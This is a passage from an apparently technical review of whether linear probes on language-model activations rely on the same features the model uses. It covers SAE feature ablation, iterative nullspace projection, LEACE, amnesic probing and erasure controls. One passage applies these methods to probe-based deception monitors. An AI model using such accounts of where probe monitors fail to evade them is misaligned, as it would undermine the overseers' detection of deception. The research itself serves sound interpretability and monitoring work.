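The results for truthfulness are less clear. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the shared features lowered it by 93% and changed two-thirds. The researchers suggest that checking facts uses some of the same mechanisms as generating text. The results from Llama-3.2-1B are inconclusive because its truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate at the layer they chose and had about 11 probe-only features.

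The paper's conclusion that the two circuits are causally non-overlapping is too strong. For toxicity, the probe's circuit shared 166 features with the token's circuit and had about 190 of its own. The shared features make up 47% of the probe's circuit and 32% of the token's, and the Jaccard index is 24%. For all four concepts, roughly half of the probe's circuit also contributed to the next-token prediction, and removing that half lowered the probe's score by 48% to 98%.

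The model-only column is also less informative than it looks. These sets contained about 300 to 540 features, 1.8 to 4.1 times as many as the probe-only sets, and the paper reports no control using randomly chosen features. Removing several hundred of the features that contributed most to a token is very likely to change that token. Any of these features from layers after the probe also could not have affected the probe's score, because information only flows forward.

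### Evidence that probes and models share features

An earlier study, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024), found much more overlap. It used temporarily ambiguous sentences, such as those beginning "After the politician signed the bill". A comma should come next if the politician signed the bill, but the next word could be "was" if "the bill" starts a new clause. Hanna and Mueller ranked SAE latents in Pythia-70m by their effect on the difference in probability between these two continuations.

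They also used a probe that predicts the grammatical relation between two words from their vectors, in this case whether "the bill" is the object of "signed". They ranked the latents again with the same method, using the probe's preference between the two readings instead of the model's output. Recall was 0.6 to 0.8 in the embeddings (the vectors the model starts from) and 0.35 to 0.45 in layers 3 and 4, while random lists would give almost zero.

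The high figure for the embeddings is unsurprising because both rankings take activation into account, each word activates only a few latents there, and any method of parsing the sentence has to start from its words. Layers 3 and 4 are more interesting because they contain latents for grammatical roles such as subject and object. In a separate experiment, Hanna and Mueller switched some of these latents on and others off, which reversed the model's preferred reading. Doing the same to random latents had no effect. This is evidence that the model relies on the grammatical latents, but Hanna and Mueller did not report how the probe responded, so the only evidence that the probe relies on them comes from attribution scores.

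Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, asked whether a different kind of probe draws on the same parts of the network as the model's answer. They had eight models answer each question 32 times and trained a probe on the last layer to predict how often the model would be right, as an estimate of its confidence.

In one experiment, they erased the subject of a question by setting its input vectors to zero, then restored the original activations at one location in the network at a time. If the same locations matter to the answer and to the probe, restoring each one should bring both back by the same proportion:

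$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{erased}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{erased}}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{erased}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{erased}}}$$

Here $m$ is the probability of the correct first token and $p$ is the probe's output. Predicting $m$ from $p$ in this way usually gave an $R^2$ above 0.6.

In another experiment, they zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time. The size of the change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though the median $R^2$ was only 0.33. Zeroing random groups of layers gave a similar result.

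These experiments show that the same layers tend to matter to the probe and the model, but not that the two use the same features. Zeroing a whole layer disrupts both even if they use entirely different features within it. Teplica and colleagues also note that zeroing an early or late MLP layer can leave a model unable to write coherent text, which could affect both the probe and the answer.

A study of individual latents found more separation. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, sorted multiple-choice questions by whether the model was right and whether it was confident. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 700 latents that were more active only when the model was uncertain, 255 that were more active only when it was wrong, and 102 that were more active in both cases. They then zeroed some of each kind:

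- **Uncertainty only:** removing the most important one lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, though 63 of the 160 they tested could go without any loss of accuracy.
- **Wrong answers only:** removing one changed accuracy by an average of 0.03 points.
- **Both:** removing 55 of them together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and made the model much more confident. Random latents chosen by the same screening had almost no effect.

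The latents tied only to wrong answers predicted correctness poorly, so a good probe would gain little from using them, even though they look like features that a probe could read and the model doesn't use. By contrast, three of the latents tied to both uncertainty and error predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79. The categories also depend on how the questions are split. When Patel and colleagues split them at the median level of confidence instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5% of the latents tied only to wrong answers stayed in that category, and most of the rest moved to "both". They tested thousands of latents without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the inert ones may be false positives.

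### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from the unit of analysis, because whole layers nearly always look more shared between the probe and the model than the individual features inside them. The choice of ranking also matters, as the Gemma truth probe shows.

The result also depends on the concept, because ablating a fixed number of features works only if the model concentrates the concept in a few of them. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses prompts that call for wording that expresses either possibility or necessity. Zeroing the 20 latents most specific to possibility made the model switch to confident wording on all 206 possibility prompts that it had previously got right. Zeroing the 20 most specific to necessity changed nothing. The paper's explanation is that confident wording is the model's default and draws on many features, so removing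 20 of them isn't enough. A probe for necessity could rely on the same 20 latents as the model and still appear to use features that the model doesn't need.

Redundancy and strong preferences can also hide a model's reliance on a feature, especially when the researcher counts only changed answers. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), GPT-2 had to work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Removing a latent for a particular name lowered the model's preference for that name by an average of 0.67 on prompts where it was the right answer. Yet removing 15 such latents together left 98.4% of answers correct. The change in the model's raw scores would reveal these small contributions, which a count of changed answers mostly misses.

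Results also vary with the layer. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) examines how speech language models identify a speaker's emotion. Some of the emotion information lies outside the directions used directly to score the answer options. In Qwen2-Audio, replacing this information with that of another emotion had the most influence in the middle layers, where later layers can still convert it into a usable form. Even there, it shifted the raw scores towards the new emotion but rarely changed the answer. Close to the output, the directions used directly for scoring had more influence. A probe can therefore share more features with the model at one layer than at another, even if it is equally accurate at both.

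Perhaps the most important difference is whether the measured output should express the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform…", where the model might predict "removed". The model can represent the message as toxic without predicting a toxic next word. If ablating the toxicity probe's features doesn't change the prediction, we learn little about whether the model would use those features to answer "Is this message toxic?" In the Gemma truth experiment, by contrast, the answer is a judgement about truth.

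Hanna and Mueller show how much this choice can matter, even for the same sentences. They gave Gemma-2-2B sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The model answered 71% to 83% of these questions correctly, depending on the type of sentence. But the latents behind its answers had a Jaccard index of 0% to 0.2% with those behind its next-word predictions, and changing the grammatical latents barely affected the answers. A grammar probe could share many of the features the model uses to predict the next word, but almost none of those it uses to answer a question about the same sentence. For a deception monitor, the researcher should therefore measure the deceptive answers themselves, on the kinds of prompts the monitor will be used on.

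## Erasing a property completely and refitting the probe as a check

If a researcher removes features while the model runs and its answer stays the same, the model may not rely on the property, or it may have used another copy of it. Refitting the probe helps distinguish these cases. The researcher keeps removing features until a new probe does no better than guessing, and only then looks at the model's answer. The refitted probe's score is a check made before the main result, whereas in remove-and-retrain tests such as ROAR it is the result.

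This design tests whether the model relies on the property in any form that a linear probe could read at that layer, not whether the model uses the same copy as a particular probe. If a vector holds two copies of the property, complete erasure deletes both, so the model and the probe both fail even if they used different copies. An unchanged answer is more informative. If no linear probe can find the property and the model still answers correctly, the model did not need the features that the original probe reads at that layer.

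### Removing one direction

To remove a probe's direction $w$ from a hidden vector, scale it to length 1, $\hat{w} = w / \lVert w \rVert$, and subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The original probe now gives the same prediction for every input, because $w \cdot h' = 0$. A new probe may still succeed. Take the earlier cancellation example, $h_1 = z + \eta$ and $h_2 = \eta$, where $z$ is the death year with a variance of 1, but let the noise $\eta$ have a variance of only 1/16. The probe computes $h_1 - h_2 = z$ and is always right. Removing its direction, $(1, -1)$, leaves both coordinates equal to $z/2 + \eta$. A refitted probe then has an $R^2$ of

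$$\frac{(1/2)^2}{1/4 + 1/16} = 0.8$$

The direction that best predicts a property is generally not the only direction that carries it.

*Refit the Probe*, by Yuhang Jiang, measures how often a refitted probe can still recover a property after one direction has been removed, using small networks. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer model on three formal tasks, with four training runs for each combination. In Parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the second task, it tracks how three objects have been rearranged, and in Dyck, it counts how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original probe in 58 of the 60 runs.

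Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, asked language models which of two chatbot answers was better, and trained probes to predict human preferences from the models' hidden vectors. The probes agreed with people more often than the models' own judgements did. To test whether the models used the features the probes had found, they removed the probe's direction from the last token's vector after every layer, in five models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by between −0.01 and 0.03. They took this as evidence that the models do not use those features when judging, but refitting the probe after the removal might have changed that conclusion.

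Maiya and colleagues do not report refitting a probe on the edited vectors, so other directions may still encode the preference. They acknowledge that several linear classifiers may do the task well and that their method finds only one. They also point out that their probes read the vector at an answer already written into the prompt, whereas the model has to choose its answer one token earlier. A near-zero effect from removing one direction is weak evidence that the models do not use the probes' features, although that may be true.

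### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method that repeats the projection until nothing is left for a linear probe to find:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its direction out of every vector. A probe for several categories has several directions, and all of them go.
3. Fit a new probe to the projected vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common category.
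5. Combine the projections into one matrix $P$, and replace $h$ with $Ph$ while the model runs.

The method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) because it repeatedly projects representations onto a probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that the probe's weights map to zero. For a yes-or-no property, each round removes one direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, so $n$ rounds remove $n$ dimensions.

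Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on static word vectors, using words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Because INLP removes only the information that linear probes can detect, a language model's later layers, which are nonlinear, could still use what remains.

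INLP can also remove more than necessary. In the two-coordinate example, the second round removes the direction $(1, 1)$, which leaves nothing in either coordinate. This erases both the death year and $\eta$, which the model might need for something else. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well, and it changed the relationships between other words less.

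### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does the whole job in one step. For a single numerical property, it reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\hat{y} - \bar{y}}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y})}\, c$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction of a least-squares probe with no penalty, $\bar{y}$ is the average of the property, and $c$ lists the covariance of each coordinate with the property. In words, it subtracts from every coordinate the part that the probe's prediction accounts for. For a least-squares probe, the covariance of $\hat{y}$ with $y$ equals the variance of $\hat{y}$, so the edited vector's covariance with $y$ is $c - c = 0$.

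In the example, $\hat{y} = z$ and $c = (1, 0)$, so LEACE subtracts $z$ from the first coordinate and leaves $(\eta, \eta)$, which contains the noise but not the death year. Of all the linear edits (with a constant allowed) that remove the covariance, this one changes the vectors least in average squared distance.

The guarantee for categories rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, if and only if every category has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a category is at least its loss on that category's average vector. If the averages are all the same, the classifier can do no better than if it received the same vector every time, which would make its output a constant guess. For a numerical property such as a death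 year, the guarantee covers squared error.

The guarantee does not cover every score a researcher might use for the check. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that groups with equal averages can still differ under AUROC. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 the rest. Both average 0, but a random member of the second group outranks a random member of the first 75% of the time. So the refit check should use the loss that the guarantee covers, and a researcher who also wants to rule out other linear scores has to test for them separately.

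### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure how this kind of erasure affects the model's behaviour. They used INLP to erase six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's final vectors, then had BERT predict words from the edited vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

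| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

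A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance to the model (0.085, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the erasures differed enormously in size. Erasing grammatical relations removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage. The phrase results are the most convincing because the probes were accurate and the erasures were small and did not harm the model's predictions.

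The choice of erasure method can change where a property seems to matter. *LEACE* repeats the experiment for basic parts of speech, erasing them from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little damage before layer 8. The layer-6 peak may therefore come from deleting hundreds of dimensions rather than from losing part-of-speech information.

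Erasing a property from one layer also doesn't keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues erased basic parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers can rebuild the property from whatever the linear erasure missed. *LEACE* deals with this by erasing the property at every layer in turn, calculating each edit from vectors that the earlier edits have changed. Erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction error of Meta's LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. A researcher using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

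### Full erasure after a null result

Jiang's experiments show how far a complete erasure can change the conclusion. The measure is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that the deletion destroys:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

According to the main text of *Refit the Probe*, removing one direction cost the small models at most 4.9% on Parity and the rearrangement task, which looks like evidence that they don't use the property. Erasing up to 100 of their 128 dimensions with INLP cost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 0.039. (An appendix gives larger losses for single directions, 19% and 32% in two of the Parity models, so the contrast may be less extreme than the main text suggests.)

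Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and repeated the erasure with up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. Pythia is a transformer, and Mamba processes text with a running state instead of attention. Guessing scores 50% on Parity and about 9% on Dyck.

| Model and task | Probe before erasure | Refitted probe after | Relative loss, erasure | Relative loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
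| Pythia, Parity | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba, Parity | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia, Dyck | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba, Dyck | 98.7% | 49.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

For Mamba on Parity, removing a single direction had lowered performance by 0.02%. That direction was a poor target because the vectors varied no more along it than along a random one, so removing it hardly changed them. The larger erasure had a large effect that random deletion did not reproduce.

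The third column shows why researchers should report the refitted probe's score. Most of these erasures were partial, since only 4 of 16 runs got the probe down to chance, and Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on what a complete erasure would cause. On Dyck, erasing a random subspace of the same size also damaged Pythia a lot, so much of its 0.92 may have nothing to do with nesting depth. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity.

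The models are small and the tasks are artificial, and the erasure removes only what a linear probe can decode. The probed property was also the answer that each model was trained to give. A model that solves Parity near its last layer must represent the parity somewhere, so it is unsurprising that it needs the parity. The experiment is more useful as a test of the methods, because the models almost certainly used the property, yet removing one direction often suggested that they did not.

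One run is harder to interpret. In a small Mamba model trained on Parity, erasing 23 directions lowered the refitted probe's accuracy to 51.4%, yet the model lost no accuracy. Jiang describes the property as linearly undecodable at that layer, but the layer was the last of four. If only a normalisation step and a linear output follow it, as is usual, that output is nearly a linear probe itself, and it could still decode the parity. The refitted probe may have missed a direction that the model's output used.

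### Erasing too much

The main objection to amnesic probing is that a probe may use features that do not belong to the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the property's own features predict it perfectly. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. If an unrelated feature agrees with the property on those nearest examples, giving that feature some weight widens the margin.

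For example, let $p$ be a coordinate that comes from the property and $m$ a coordinate that the model uses for its own task. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of input:

| Property | $p$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 |
| Present | 3 | −1 |
| Absent | −1 | −1 |
| Absent | −3 | 1 |

The signs of $p$ and $p + m$ both always give the right label, but $p + m$ has a larger margin ($\sqrt{2}$ rather than 1), so the probe uses both coordinates equally. Projecting out the probe's direction turns the second coordinate from $m$ into $(m - p)/2$. A model that answers according to the sign of $m$ now receives 0, −2, 0 and 2. It has to guess on the half of the inputs where the value is 0, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, although it never used $p$. A new probe can still predict the property better than chance, so INLP continues, and after the second round the model has to guess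 on every input.

LEACE avoids the damage in this case. The average of $m$ is the same whether the property is present or absent, so LEACE changes only $p$. It would change $m$ too if the property and the model's task were correlated across the whole dataset, as they often are.

Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers trained not to use the property, by training them only on examples where it never varied. On MultiNLI, the task was to detect contradictions and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". INLP reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, but not when they were uncorrelated. On two sets of tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers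 relied on the properties. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because on artificial text, a few rounds of erasure mixed the features together and made the classifier more sensitive to the property than before.

### Erasing too little

The opposite error also occurs. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses inference problems in which two sentences differ by a single noun phrase. The right answer depends on two properties, how the two phrases are related and whether the context reverses the direction of the implication. For example, "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I saw no dog" does not imply "I saw no animal". A model that solves such problems should fail once these properties are erased.

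The table shows the results of applying INLP to the final vector of a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The model's accuracy before erasure was 79.8%.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in the model's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.06 |
| Direction of the context | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.09 |
| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.32 |
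| The correct answer itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.57 |

Erasing the correct answer barely affected the model's ability to give it. Of the five models, only a second version of RoBERTa showed a large drop, of 16.5 points. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removes too few directions when a property has only two or three values and the vector is large and redundant.

The unchanged accuracy also does not show that the model ignores these properties. The paper describes the model's last step as linear. If that is right, a linear classifier still finds the answer about 78% of the time in vectors from which INLP had supposedly erased it, so the erasure was incomplete. If the last step instead includes a nonlinear layer, as the standard RoBERTa classifier does, the model may have used information that linear probes cannot read.

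They also tried the reverse, keeping only the directions that INLP would remove. The model's accuracy then rose faster than with random directions when the kept directions were those for the correct answer, for both properties together, or for the relation between the phrases, but not clearly when they were those for the direction of the context. Like low-first deletion, this tests whether the kept directions are enough for the task, so it can detect useful information even when the vector holds other copies of it.

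### Controls for an erasure

As in the deletion tests, the basic control is to repeat the test with many random sets of directions, matched in number and similar in variance. Rozanova and colleagues found that keeping as few as three random directions could give accuracy close to the full model's or much lower, depending on which directions were drawn. Jiang compared each probe direction with 200 random directions of similar variance and found that removing any one of the random directions had almost no effect.

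Random controls do not show whether the erased directions contained something besides the property. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues restored the property by attaching the correct label to each erased vector, then retrained the output step and checked whether word accuracy recovered. For basic parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, above its original level. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so erasure had removed other useful information. The test is lenient because retraining can also repair some damage unrelated to the property.

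Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these concerns into two scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit removes or changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it disturbs other properties. Both come from separate validation probes, which they trained on different sentences and on data where the properties were uncorrelated, so that the probes would be less likely to confuse one property with another. For removing a property with two values, completeness is

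$$1 - 2\,\lvert q - 0.5 \rvert$$

where $q$ is the probability that the validation probe gives to one of the values. It is 1 when the probe is undecided and 0 when the probe is certain.

Canby and colleagues edited the grammatical number of a sentence's subject in BERT's last layer and used the number of another noun to measure selectivity. At the setting that best balanced completeness and selectivity, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the vector from singular to plural or back instead of erasing the difference, scored 1.00 and 0.72. They argue that the objections of Kumar and colleagues therefore apply mainly to erasure, and that replacing one value with another is more reliable. This evidence comes from one model and one grammatical task.

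INLP's low score may also exaggerate its failure. Canby and colleagues did not refit the validation probes after the edit, and they acknowledge that vectors with no grammatical number are unlike the data those probes were trained on. Probes can make wrong predictions with high confidence on such vectors. A new probe fitted to the edited vectors is a more direct test of whether the property remains, while the unchanged validation probes are still useful for checking the other properties. Neither kind of probe should be trained on the examples used to fit the erasure, since an edit can hide a property in those examples but leave traces of it in new text.
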